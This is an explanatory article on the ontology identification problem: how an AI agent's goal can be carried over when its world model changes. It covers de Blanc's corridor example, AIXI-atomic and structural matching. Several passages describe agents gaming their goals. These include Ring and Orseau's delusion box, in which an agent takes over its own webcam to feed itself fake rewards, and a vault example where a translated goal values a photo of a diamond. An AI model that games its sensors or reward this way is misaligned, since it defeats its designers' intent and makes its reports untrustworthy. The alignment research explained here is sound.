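# Locating a goal in a new world model by matching structure

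## What happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world is replaced?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. It needs a model of its surroundings to predict what each action will do, and a way to score those predictions. The score usually comes from a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent should prefer. The rule has to use the model's terms, so if the model consists of rooms and doors, the goal has to refer to rooms and doors. But an agent that learns will eventually replace its model with a better one, which may contain nothing that corresponds to the old terms.

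Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists. Computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality, as Pärnpuu explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu. In this narrower sense, an agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and relations from which it builds its world model. A goal's referent is the thing in the world, or in a model of it, that the goal is about. An agent is in an ontological crisis when it has replaced the ontology in which its programmers stated its goal, so that the goal is no longer well defined.

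Pärnpuu credits Peter de Blanc with first defining the problem. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function is defined in terms of their movement. If the agent's model is replaced with a quantum one, atoms are no longer sharply defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The region's temperature has not changed, but the agent has no way to compute whether one outcome is better than another.

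People go through something similar. A common example, used on the *ontological crisis* reference page of the online forum LessWrong, is a believer who loses faith in God. In Pärnpuu's version, a woman who helped the poor because the Bible told her to may still want to help them afterwards, but she has to find a new basis for that goal in the world as she now sees it. Programmers would like an artificial agent to adapt its goal reliably, and in a way that leads to the same result in the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a goal refers to inside a model whose form nobody knew when they set the goal.

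### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a test case that avoids the vagueness of human goals. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks for a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given an absurdly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. Yudkowsky also described an easier "unreflective" version, in which the physics the agent reasons about cannot affect the computer and the agent never has to outguess a rival. He thought the remaining problem in that version was plausibly just ontology identification.

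The definition is about as precise as a goal's can be, but two things remain unknown. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a site Yudkowsky founded to explain such topics, calls them the unknown substrate and the unknown representation.

The substrate is whatever diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon has six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but we can't be sure that quarks are the most basic layer. A utility function that refers to the most basic layer therefore depends on current physics being right about what that layer is.

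The representation is the form that diamonds take inside the agent's own model. Even a programmer with a perfect theory of physics has to find which parts of that model represent carbon. In LessWrong's *ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same problem, the programmer shows the machine graphite, buckytubes and a diamond through a webcam and notes which parts of the model respond. The machine then rewrites its model to run faster, and the programmer is left again with ones and zeroes they can't interpret. Arbital expects changes in representation to cause trouble much earlier than changes in physics, since a learner will find a more efficient way to encode diamonds long before it finds new physics. A realistic agent would also work at several levels of detail at once, reasoning about wings when it designs an aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry, and Arbital knew of no formal theory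 of how to reason with such a model.

### AIXI-atomic

The unknown substrate is the easier of the two to make precise, and the standard way to do it starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every computable rule for its environment as a hypothesis, written as a program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs predicted observations and rewards. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets out, the prior probability falls exponentially with complexity, so shorter programs start with more weight, and a program of n bits starts with about 2⁻ⁿ. AIXI then updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

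Suppose a programmer wants AIXI to maximize diamonds instead of rewards. A hypothesis's outputs are easy to interpret because they have to match the bits coming from the webcam, but its internal workings can take any form. The best predictor might contain an atom-by-atom simulation in an unfamiliar format. In an extreme example given by both Arbital and LessWrong, it might simulate a universe where an advanced civilization is trying to predict AIXI's next observation. There is no general rule for working out how much diamond an arbitrary program represents. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states the mismatch formally. The goal is about atoms, but the history to be scored consists of a Turing machine (an idealized computer program) and a record of inputs and outputs.

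An obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses the programmer can read, as in the imaginary agent AIXI-atomic. Its programmers know physics as it stood around 1910, before anyone had worked out what a nucleus contains. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, up to 10¹⁰⁰ of them in LessWrong's version, in one fixed format. Each atom has a type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. Diamond is defined as a type-6 atom whose list holds exactly four other type-6 atoms, and a short program can count these in any universe the agent considers. A known function turns simulated light falling on the simulated webcam into predicted pixels. The agent weighs the universes by probability, predicts what each action would do in each of them, and takes the action with the most expected diamond over some future period.

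A classical model of atoms can't explain even some things that people had already measured by 1910, such as how hot bodies glow. The thought experiment therefore lets the simulation rules include whatever ad hoc corrections are needed to reproduce the phenomena the programmers knew about.

AIXI-atomic, running in the real universe, sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics that its programmers never saw. No universe on its list has nuclei with parts, but updating on evidence can only move probability among the universes on the list, so one of them must still end up the most probable. One candidate is a world of ordinary atoms with a special exception written in for every strange reading. Its description grows with each experiment, and each extra bit halves its weight. Another candidate is a world of ordinary atoms in which a huge computer, itself built from classical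 atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the webcam. The computer takes many extra bits to describe, but they are added only once. If it takes a million, this world overtakes the one with exceptions after about a million bits of surprising data, and its lead grows with every further experiment.

The utility function still works in this world, where it counts type-6 atoms. But on the winning hypothesis, a diamond on the laboratory bench is a pattern in the computer's memory with no type-6 atoms in it, so it scores nothing. The only diamonds that score are in the outer universe where the computer stands, so the agent will choose its actions for whatever effect they might have there. Both write-ups say only that the resulting behaviour is not obvious.

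Letting in hypotheses with other physics does not fix this by itself. In a variant on LessWrong, the agent does believe in quantum universes, but its utility function finds no type-6 atoms there and returns 0. Suppose the evidence puts all but one millionth of the probability on such universes. They add zero to every action's score, so they don't affect which action ranks highest. The agent's choice depends only on the remaining millionth, made up of classical universes that contain a simulating computer. That small probability scales every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. Assigning quantum universes a constant utility therefore leads to the same behaviour as assigning them no probability.

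Ideally, the agent would conclude that "carbon atom" had meant "nucleus with six protons" all along, and would count those. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem, and its article says that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. That is a little unfair to de Blanc, who had published a procedure for small models in 2011, though he himself called it ad hoc. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can involve a choice, such as whether to count carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but he could decide this in advance only because he already knew about neutrons, and programmers in 1910 could not have left instructions either way.

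A commenter under the Arbital article objects that the whole problem is an artefact of the toy example, since nobody would hand-code "carbon" as type 6 in a serious system. In the commenter's view, the system would learn what words refer to from its observations, and whatever mechanism taught it the concept of a programmer under one physics could find programmers again under the next. This seems right about hand-coding, which Arbital does not recommend either. But a learned concept also has to refer to the right thing after the change, and there is no written definition to check it against if it doesn't. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world looks like a real problem.

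### Goals defined on sensor readings

AIXI in its original form avoids ontological crises because its goal depends only on observations, whose format stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes. A goal such as "make the number on the reward channel high" therefore stays well defined whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. De Blanc considers this approach but rejects it because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function on whole histories of interaction, but those histories still consist of actions and observations.

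A capable agent can separate the stand-in from what it stands for. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled this with a "delusion box", a device that rewrites the agent's observations, using a program the agent supplies, before they reach it. Take an agent whose utility is a reward between 0 and 1, contained in its observations. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least p, since the agent can set it to show a reward of 1 permanently. Abstaining is worth at most pr + (1 − p). The agent therefore does better by using the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If it would average half the maximum reward without the box, the threshold is two thirds, and Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can raise p as high as necessary.

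Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for an agent whose goal is defined on its observations and for one that tries to predict its observations well. Only an agent built to seek knowledge mostly leaves the box alone. They acknowledge that these are arguments, not full proofs, but the mechanism is fairly clear. An AIXI rewarded for seeing diamonds would benefit from taking over its own webcam and showing itself pictures of diamonds.

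Every agent has to decide on the strength of its observations, of course. The alternative is to use them as evidence about the world and attach the goal to the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offers his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of what he believes about the dogs, with no dog in view. In his formal version the agent first settles on the most probable model of its environment, then averages a utility over the hidden states that the model says may lie behind the history so far:

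u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the model, and z runs over the possible histories of its hidden states. The agent no longer gains by feeding itself false pictures, because the pictures are only evidence about z. Hibbard demonstrates this on two small examples but offers no general proof. He also notes that because the agent has to learn q, the designers must write u before they know what the hidden states are. They can only supply a specification, such as a description or some images of a person, for the agent to match to structures in the model it learns. The specification may match nothing, so a goal about things beyond the sensors brings back the problem of finding what the goal refers to.

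### A map from new states to old

De Blanc illustrates the problem with a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, a, b, c and d, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. Its utility function gives 1 to square d and 0 to the others. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares, 1 to 5. The old utility function is not defined for square 5, because the old model had no such state.

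But suppose the agent also has a translation map, a function from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map sends 1 to a, 2 to b, 4 to c and 5 to d. Square 3 has no obvious counterpart, so the map can be probabilistic and send it to b or c with probability 1/2 each. The agent scores a new state by translating it and looking up the old score. Square 5 translates to d and gets 1, and every other square gets 0, so the agent walks to the right-hand end of the longer corridor. If U is the utility function on old states and φ is the map, the new utility of a state s is U(φ(s)), or the average of U(φ(s)) where φ is probabilistic. If the old utilities had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the five squares would get 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

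A different map gives a different goal. If the first map is flipped, so that 1 goes to d and 5 goes to a, the same procedure sends the agent to the left-hand end. The flipped map fits the layout just as well, because a row of squares with two dead ends looks the same from either side. The agent's commands and sensors rule it out, because they carry over from one model to the other. "Move right" is the same command in both, and the same reading, "right end", appears at d in the old corridor and at 5 in the new one. Elements like these, whose identity in both models is given in advance, are anchors. Without anchors, the flipped map would be a spurious correspondence, a translation map that fits the available evidence but sends a concept to the wrong referent.

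In the corridor, the anchors are right next to the goal. Diamonds are far removed from the webcam's readings, and two models can make exactly the same testable predictions while having radically different internal structures, a point *Natural Latents* (2025) traces to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Anchors alone will therefore often leave many possible maps between the models. Structural matching is the proposal to choose among these maps by how well they line up the relations, dynamics and predictions of the two models. De Blanc's criterion, which looks for a map that lets each model simulate the other, is an early instance. Once a map is chosen, the new utility function can be calculated from it, but it is still an open question which map to use and whether the structure of the two models is enough to decide.

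## Can matching the old model to the new one carry the goal across?

De Blanc had a program search for the corridor's translation map, on the principle that a good map lets each model reproduce the other's behaviour. In his plan, programmers would run such a search before switching the agent on. They would build one model that they understand, state the goal in its terms, and specify the other models the agent might come to believe in, perhaps as a family whose members differ in a few numbers. The program would then translate the goal into each of these models, so the agent would start with a complete utility function. If the translations were good, this would avoid the fault in the version of AIXI-atomic that believed in quantum universes but valued every outcome in them equally.

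The paper works through the simplest case, with one old model, O₀, and one new model, O₁.

### Finite state models

The method covers only what de Blanc calls finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces a sensor reading. Both the move and the reading can involve chance. The possible actions and readings belong to the agent's body, so de Blanc assumes that both models share them. The models differ only in their hidden states and in how those states behave.

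Two kinds of table describe a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix, Tˣ, with a column for every current state and a row for every next state. The model also has one output matrix, A, with a column for every state and a row for every reading. The entries are probabilities, and each column adds up to 1.

In the corridor, the agent can step left (L) or right (R), and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one:

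```
Old corridor (columns: squares a, b, c, d)

T₀ᴸ = 1 1 0 0     T₀ᴿ = 0 0 0 0     A₀ = 1 0 0 0   left end
      0 0 1 0           1 0 0 0          0 1 1 0   neither end
      0 0 0 1           0 1 0 0          0 0 0 1   right end
      0 0 0 0           0 0 1 1

New corridor (columns: squares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

T₁ᴸ = 1 1 0 0 0     T₁ᴿ = 0 0 0 0 0     A₁ = 1 0 0 0 0   left end
      0 0 1 0 0           1 0 0 0 0          0 1 1 1 0   neither end
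      0 0 0 1 0           0 1 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 1   right end
      0 0 0 0 1           0 0 1 0 0
      0 0 0 0 0           0 0 0 1 1
```

The third column of T₀ᴸ, for instance, has its 1 in the second row, because a left step from c leads to b. The translation map φ is the same kind of table, with a column for each of the five new squares and a row for each of the four old ones. Each column lists the probabilities that a new square translates to a, b, c or d.

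### What the map should satisfy

De Blanc wants φ to have three properties. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states must not matter. (The names of the actions and readings do matter, since these are the anchors.) Second, if the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, meaning a one-to-one renaming of states that leaves every transition and reading unchanged. Third, φ should be nearly an isomorphism when the models are nearly isomorphic. The second property is a special case of the third, though De Blanc admits that it may seem irrelevant because an agent has no need to replace a model with a renamed copy.

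He defends the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. This is plausible for two corridors but weaker for his opening example, in which an agent moves from classical to quantum physics, because the old model resembles reality only in some respects and the new one may have no states that look like atoms.

To measure how close a map comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc starts from bisimulation, a computer science term for two systems that can simulate each other. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) defines an exact version for models of what people know. If its labels are replaced with actions and sensor readings, a bisimulation is a relation between the states of two models that meets two conditions. Linked states must give the same sensor reading, and whenever either model can take an action from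 a linked state, the other must be able to take the same action and reach a state linked to the first model's new state.

No such relation exists between the two corridors. If one did, it would link some pair of squares. Enough left steps from that pair bring both models to their left ends, so the relation must link a with 1. Three right steps from there lead to d in the old corridor and 4 in the new one, so it must link these too. But linked squares must have the same reading, and the reading is "right end" at d and "neither end" at 4.

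When an agent changes its model because of a surprising observation, there will be no exact bisimulation between the old model and the new one. Models with an exact bisimulation between them predict the same readings for every sequence of actions, so no evidence could favour one over the other. An agent might switch between such models to save computing time, but an agent that learns something new needs an approximate standard for matching its old model to its new one.

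### The quantity to minimise

For the approximate version, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, we can use one model to predict the result of an action in the other. To predict a left step in the new corridor, we translate the current square with φ, take the left step in the old corridor, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. As a matrix product, read from right to left, this is φ⁻¹T₀ᴸφ, which should be close to T₁ᴸ.

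De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. If p is the true distribution and q the prediction, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · ln(p(i) / q(i))

where i runs over the possible outcomes. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and infinite when q gives no chance to something that can happen. In the corridor every true outcome is certain, so the divergence is simply ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the prediction gave to the correct outcome. A prediction of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3. For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences of their columns. The program looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

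Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first term measures how well the old model predicts the new model's state transitions, summed over all actions. The second measures how closely the two models' readings agree when the agent translates a new state into an old one. The third and fourth terms make the same comparisons in the other direction.

The paper's formula mistakenly gives the sensor terms as D(A₁ ‖ φ⁻¹A₀φ) and D(A₀ ‖ φA₁φ⁻¹), but these matrix products aren't defined. In the corridor, A₀φ has three rows, one for each reading, while φ⁻¹ can only multiply a table with four rows, one for each old square. The extra map is also unnecessary, because both models have the same readings. The formula above follows de Blanc's prose, where he compares A₀φ with A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ with A₀.

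In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter complains that nothing explains the choice of Kullback-Leibler divergence and worries that it is not symmetric, since D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ. The first complaint is fair, but the asymmetry seems harmless because the four terms treat the old and new models alike, so exchanging the models along with their maps leaves the total unchanged. The corridor shows why the true distribution has to come first. A left step can end on any of four squares in the new corridor but only three in the old one, so the old model can't predict all four with certainty. Some of its predictions must put probability on squares where the agent never lands. With p and q exchanged, any such prediction would make the total infinite, and no map would be better than any other.

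### The result in the corridor

De Blanc minimised the total by hill climbing. The program starts from random maps, makes small changes, keeps those that improve the score, and stops when no small change helps. The place where it stops may be only a local optimum, which is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Ten runs ended in several different local optima. De Blanc prints only the best result and gives no scores, so a reader can't tell how often the search went wrong or how close the runners-up came. The best pair of maps was:

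```
φ     1   2   3      4   5        φ⁻¹   a   b      c      d

a     1   0   0      0   0        1     1   0.014  0.001  0
b     0   1   0.503  0   0        2     0   0.715  0      0
c     0   0   0.496  1   0        3     0   0.270  0.283  0
d     0   0   0      0   1        4     0   0      0.715  0
                                  5     0   0      0      1
```

φ splits square 3 almost evenly between b and c because of how the square behaves when the agent moves. If φ always sent 3 to b, a left step in the old corridor would lead from b to a, which φ⁻¹ translates to square 1. The correct answer, square 2, would have zero probability, and the total would be infinite. If φ always sent 3 to c, the right step would fail in the same way. A nearly even split gives both moves some chance of a correct prediction and makes the total as low as possible. The flipped map also has an infinite total,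 because it predicts "right end" for square 1.

For example, a left step from square 4 should lead to square 3. φ sends 4 to c in the old model, where the step leads to b, and φ⁻¹ then gives square 3 a probability of 0.270, so this prediction adds about 1.3 to the total score. Over all squares and actions, the printed maps score about 6.9, of which 5.3 comes from the old model's predictions of the new model's moves, 1.6 from predictions in the other direction, and almost nothing from the sensor readings. The search will return its best map even for two unrelated models, and De Blanc does not propose a score above which an agent should conclude that two models are too different to translate between.

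The printed maps are probably very slightly short of the optimum, because moving the 0.014 in the column for b from square 1 to square 2 makes some predictions better and none worse. Otherwise the maps fit the corrected formula well. If square 3 splits evenly, and b translates to 2 and c to 4 with the same probability, and both otherwise translate to 3, the total is lowest when that probability is about 0.71, close to the 0.715 that De Blanc's search found.

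He also observes that φφ⁻¹ and φ⁻¹φ are both close to the identity matrix, so translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end squares and roughly true of b and c, which return to themselves about 85% of the time. (One entry for c is misprinted as 0.137 and should be 0.001, since the column would otherwise add up to about 1.14.) It is not true of square 3, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as square 2, or as square 4, than as itself. Some loss is unavoidable when five states pass through four. No pair of maps could return a new square to itself more than 80% of the time on average, and these two do so about 74% of the time.

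Once the program has φ, the agent can translate its goal. If the goal is to stand on a single old square, the new utilities are that square's row in φ. The utilities for the goal of standing at the right-hand end, (0, 0, 0, 1), become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), as de Blanc hoped.

He mentions one other just about plausible answer, that the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. In the old corridor, square d was both the right-hand end and three steps from the left-hand end. In the new corridor, the right-hand end is square 5, and the square three steps from the left-hand end is 4. The method chooses 5 because the sensor reads "right end" at both d and 5. The programmers' reason for wanting the agent at d does not affect the choice.

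### Goals on the middle squares

The right-hand end is an easy case because it has a distinctive reading in both models. Suppose instead that the goal had been to stand on the second square, with utilities (0, 1, 0, 0). The same φ turns this into (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). Square 3 now has about half the utility of square 2, though only one square had any utility under the old goal.

The blur makes no difference to an agent that can reach any square, because it will still go to square 2. It matters when the agent has to accept risks. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of reaching square 2 and will end up somewhere worthless if it fails, but can reach square 3 for certain. Under the translated goal, the gamble is worth 0.4 and square 3 is worth 0.503, so the agent chooses square 3. Averaging treats square 3 as if it were a coin toss between b and c, although the agent knows where it is standing.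 The agent is uncertain about what the old goal meant, and it has converted that uncertainty into a lower but definite value for a place that the programmers never considered.

Not every goal in the middle suffers from this. "Stand on either middle square", or (0, 1, 1, 0), becomes (0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0), which is as sharp as the original. The problem arises when a goal distinguishes b from c, because both give the reading "neither end" and only the effects of moving tell them apart. In a longer corridor, nearly all the squares would be like b and c. Graded goals are also distorted. If the old utilities rise evenly from left to right, the first step to the right is worth twice as much as the second in the new model.

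Since every new utility is an average of old ones, no state in the new model can have a higher utility than the best state in the old model, or a lower one than the worst. That works for a goal about one end of a corridor, but it would work much less well for an open-ended goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, if the new model allowed for far more diamond than the old one did.

### Limits

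De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. He describes it as ad hoc, defined for only one class of models, and computationally intractable for large ones. It is intractable because φ needs an entry for every pair of an old state and a new state. If each model describes just 20 yes-or-no features of the world, φ has about a trillion entries, and φ⁻¹ has as many again. He suggests that later work look for efficient ways to match larger models that have internal structure, such as separate objects and features, and he leaves continuous models to others.

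He left two further problems open that affect the anchors. One is what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change. The sensor terms compare the models reading by reading, but a new camera would give readings that the old model doesn't include. The other is a change of time step. If one step in the new model lasts half as long as in the old one, the formula would still compare one step with one step. It would then match a half-finished action to a finished one, making a good map look bad.

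Finally, he questions his choice to separate uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about which state the world is in. A programmer could instead write one large model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. He also thinks it would help to find out how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes.

### Later work

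There was little direct follow-up. Five years later, Pärnpuu wrote that the small literature on the problem had treated it only superficially. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it models, cites de Blanc's paper on the problem when discussing how models at different levels of detail relate. There seems to be no published test of the algorithm on anything larger than the corridor. In the forum discussion, another commenter calls the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical questions.

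Philosophers of science use the term "bridge law" for a rule that connects a category in one theory with a category in another, such as the rule connecting heat with the motion of molecules. Pärnpuu thinks that crises which such laws can resolve may be the easiest. De Blanc's φ is in effect a table of bridge laws with probabilities attached, which a search finds without a scientist proposing them, so the method might suit these crises. Pärnpuu expects the move to quantum physics to require a wider understanding of the new theory as well as bridge laws.

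*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a related idea, a "linear ontology translation", for ontologies that describe each situation by a list of numbers, one for each feature. The translation is a linear function that turns the new list into the old one exactly, for every situation. If the old goal was a weighted sum of old features, substituting the translation turns it into a weighted sum of new ones without approximation. But this needs an exact match, and both ontologies must describe the same, already identified situations, whereas De Blanc's two models share only their actions and readings.

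The closest mathematical relative comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines a distance between a state in one decision process and a state in another. Leaving aside how actions are paired, this distance is the difference between the immediate rewards plus γ times the distance between the next states, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When the next state is random, the second term uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other, measured by this same distance between states. De Blanc's measure, by contrast, penalizes a prediction that misses by one square as much as one that misses by four.

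Suppose an agent in the new process treats each state as the nearest state in the old process by this distance, and takes the available action closest to the one that was best there. It then loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its nearest old one, which is 20 times that distance for γ = 0.9. The two processes can have different sets of actions, which partly addresses one of de Blanc's open problems.

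The distance needs rewards in both processes, and an agent in an ontological crisis has none for the new one. Without any rewards, every distance becomes 0 and every state matches every other. Sensor readings could replace the rewards, although Tao and colleagues don't consider this. If two squares with different readings count as 1 apart before their next states are taken into account, and actions match by name, then squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 are closest to a, b, c and d respectively. Square 3 is equally far from b and c. This is essentially de Blanc's map, found without hill climbing.

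The standard distance of this kind compares two states by the action on which they differ most, even if a sensible agent would never choose it. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) reports that this pessimism led to poor results when Castro and Precup transferred behaviour from one process to another in 2010. It proposes comparing states only by the actions that the agent's policy takes. De Blanc's sum is less extreme than a maximum, but it also gives equal weight to every action and every state, even states the agent will rarely visit.

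Because these distances include rewards, they also separate any two states that differ in value, which de Blanc's formula cannot do. His search picks φ without using the utility function, so a distinction on which the whole goal depends gets no extra weight. If that distinction has little effect on the readings or the moves, the map with the best score can still get it wrong.

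## How can the best-fitting match pick out the wrong thing?

De Blanc's search sent the agent to the correct end of the longer corridor because, given both the readings and the commands, no wrong map fit nearly as well as the right one. With weaker constraints on the map, a wrong map can score exactly as well as the right one. It can also score higher, because it follows the agent's sensors more closely than the right map does, or because the old model fits something else in the world better than it fits the thing the goal was about.

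### When two maps tie

Suppose, in a made-up variant that de Blanc did not consider, that the robot in the corridor has only a bumper, which reports "end" or "not end". The flipped map, which sends 1 to d, 2 to c, 4 to b and 5 to a and splits square 3 as before, now fits every reading, because the bumper reports the same thing at both ends. The commands still rule it out. A left step from square 5 should lead to square 4, but the flipped map translates 5 to a, a left step from a stays at a, and a translates back to 5. The flipped map therefore gives the correct answer, square 4, zero probability, which makes the total infinite.

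Now suppose an engineer also replaces the motor. The new one accepts two commands, X and Y, and nobody has noted which of them moves the robot left. The search then has to match the commands as well as the squares. Matching X to "left" and using the original map gives exactly the same score as matching X to "right" and using the flipped map, because the corridor is symmetric. If P is the matrix that reverses the order of the old squares, then P·T₀ᴿ·P = T₀ᴸ and A₀·P = A₀. Replacing φ with Pφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹P, and swapping the two commands, therefore leaves every term of de Blanc's total unchanged.

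The original map turns the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), but the flipped map turns them into (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which sends the robot to the left end. A search that starts from random maps is equally likely to end at either map.

A tie is harmless if all the tied maps give the agent the same preferences. A program can check this without knowing which map is right by translating the goal with each map and comparing the results. Two utility functions rank every gamble in the same way exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The goal "stand at either end", (1, 0, 0, 1), passes because both maps turn it into (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The graded goal (0, 1, 2, 3) fails because it becomes roughly (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3) under one map and (3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0) under the other, which reverses every preference. For this tie, a goal passes only if it gives mirror-image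 positions in the corridor the same utility.

The check requires a list of all the tied maps, but hill climbing finds only one map per run. A more careful program would run the search many times and keep every map that scores close to the best, although de Blanc's method doesn't define a cutoff for "close". If the maps disagree, averaging their utilities doesn't help much. In the corridor, the average is (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), so the robot would be indifferent between the ends and probably go to the nearer one.

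Ties also occur in models that machines learn. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys modern versions, which typically compress images or other sensor data into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how each action will change the list. Nobody decides in advance what each number should stand for.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, studied when a controlled world model recovers the true state of a system. They assumed that the true state z is a list of numbers that changes according to z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where a is the action and A and B are fixed tables of numbers. The learner sees the actions and a distorted view of z, such as an image, that loses no information about z. All the random quantities follow bell curves. They proved that, under two further conditions, any learner with the lowest possible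 prediction error recovers the state and its dynamics, except for an unknown rotation or reflection.

One of these conditions limits how much the parts of the state can differ in predictability. If 90% of the variance in the most predictable direction can be predicted one step ahead, then more than 81% (the square of 90%) must be predictable in the least predictable direction. Otherwise a nonlinear scrambling of the state might be as easy to predict as the state itself. The other condition is that the agent must sometimes take different actions in the same state.

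Even when both conditions hold, every rotated or reflected version of the model predicts equally well. A goal such as "make the first number as high as possible" therefore has no definite translation, because the first number of the true state may be a mixture of all the numbers in the learned one. For some other goals, the tie is harmless. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) point out in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that any cost unaffected by rotations and reflections can be carried over unchanged from the true world to the learned state. Distance from a target is such a cost. The planner that Zhang and colleagues tested uses this distance. It encodes a picture of the goal and looks for the actions whose predicted endpoint is closest.

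For the remaining goals, the actions can serve as anchors. Suppose the old model specifies how each action changes each number, and together the actions can push the state in every direction. Then the rotation has to map each action's old effect to its new one, and only one rotation does that. The labelled moves were anchors in the same way for the robot with the bumper.

### When the wrong map wins

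A tie in the scores is some warning that the match may be wrong, but in the next example, also made up, the wrong map clearly scores best. An agent guards a vault and wants a diamond to be in it. Its old model has two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", and two actions. "Wait" changes nothing and "clear" leaves the vault empty. A camera reports the vault's contents correctly 99% of the time.

The agent then learns that the camera's picture can differ from what is in the vault, for instance when somebody tapes a photograph over the lens. Its new model has four states, one for each combination of whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the camera shows one. "Wait" still changes nothing. "Clear" empties the vault and resets the camera, so the picture afterward is always empty too. The reading matches the picture 99% of the time, whatever is in the vault.

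Two translation maps suggest themselves. The diamond map translates each new state by what is in the vault, and the image map translates it by what the camera shows:

| New state | Usual reading | Diamond map | Image map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, picture of a diamond | "diamond" | diamond | diamond |
| Diamond, empty picture | "empty" | diamond | no diamond |
| No diamond, picture of a diamond | "diamond" | no diamond | diamond |
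| No diamond, empty picture | "empty" | no diamond | no diamond |

Consider a diamond with an empty picture. The diamond map translates this to "diamond", for which the old model predicts the reading "diamond" with probability 0.99. The true probability is 0.01. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.98 · ln 99 ≈ 4.5

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An empty vault with a picture of a diamond costs the same, so the diamond map pays about 9.0 for these two states. The image map pays nothing, because it always predicts the right reading.

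The moves don't favour either map. Swapping the two mixed states turns one map into the other, and "wait" keeps each of these states where it is while "clear" sends both to the same place. With the best choice of φ⁻¹ in each case, the image map scores about 4.1 in total and the diamond map about 13.7. The remaining 0.6 of the difference arises because the diamond map translates each old state back into a mixture of new states with conflicting readings. Every other map that assigns each new state to a single old one also scores worse than the image map, because it gives at least one state the wrong usual reading, which alone adds 4.5 to its score.

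The agent now values a photograph of a diamond as highly as a diamond, and it places no value on a real diamond behind a broken camera. Ring and Orseau's delusion box had this effect on agents whose goals were defined on their observations. Here the goal refers to a hidden state, as Hibbard proposed, but the translation has made it depend on the sensor again.

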